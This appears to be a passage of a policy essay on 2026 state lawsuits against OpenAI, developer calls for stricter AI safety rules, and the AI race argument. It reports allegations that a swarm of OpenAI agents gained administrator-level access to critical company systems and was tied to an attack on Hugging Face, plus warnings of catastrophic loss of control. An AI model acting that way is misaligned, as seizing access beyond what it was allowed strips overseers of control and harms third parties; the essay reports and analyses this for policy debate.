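Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack and more than five months before California sued. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office notes that AI accounts for over a third of American stock market value. The previous month, state prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs between ChatGPT and a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The civil case rests on state law against unfair trade practices, and the office is seeking damages and an end to the practices it calls deceptive and dangerous.

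By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported. The states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, as are Bird and Sunday. They acted against one of the country's leading AI developers even though a Republican president was telling states that their rules could make the country lose the AI race. But they were using consumer laws that the administration had not tried to displace, often on behalf of children, whom the administration had promised in its legislative plans to let states protect.

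Florida, which has far less to lose, sued before California did, but the cases are too different to conclude from this that California's dependence on AI money delayed it. Florida sued over alleged injuries to people using a product already on sale, while California's case concerns testing inside a company and an attack that happened six weeks after Florida sued. California filed less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack, which is fast for a case of this size.

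### Developers ask for stricter rules

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then lobbied over its replacement. In an August 2025 letter, it asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). It also warned that a liability regime could push smaller developers out of the state.

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin describes it as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to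 the law.

OpenAI's request defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but an attack on OpenAI's own systems would not, although the state alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI's separate cybersecurity proposal would address that risk by requiring better protections. Neither proposal, as reported, would raise the $1 million penalty cap.

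In September OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It could still want fewer state laws, since a company can support strict federal rules partly in the hope that they will replace state ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to a September report by the news agency ANI. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's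 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Bonta's lawyers used such warnings in their case. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also notes that OpenAI had warned for nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks, which supports the claim that the company could have foreseen the July attack. A developer that publicises a danger to win support for regulation also gives an enforcer evidence that it knew about the danger.

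These statements weaken the race argument's claim that safety rules slow developers down. Regulators have to rely heavily on companies to tell them how much a rule will slow development, and OpenAI could hardly claim that SB 53 was crippling it while asking for more duties under the same law. Vance may still be right to suspect that large companies support regulation to burden smaller ones, although a duty limited to developers above the 10^26 threshold would not reach most start-ups.

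The argument about China is largely unaffected. Amodei's plan includes cooperation between countries because an American slowdown could help a foreign rival that does not slow down too. He and the administration agree that rivalry matters, but he, unlike the administration, sees it as a reason to bind everyone to the same limits.

Competition between American companies can also be a reason to enforce. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company dropped its promise to pause because it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If an enforcer held every developer to its promises, keeping them would put each company at less of a disadvantage to its rivals. That benefit depends on consistent treatment, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is more than a public relations point. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic,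 but by early December he had announced no lawsuit against it.
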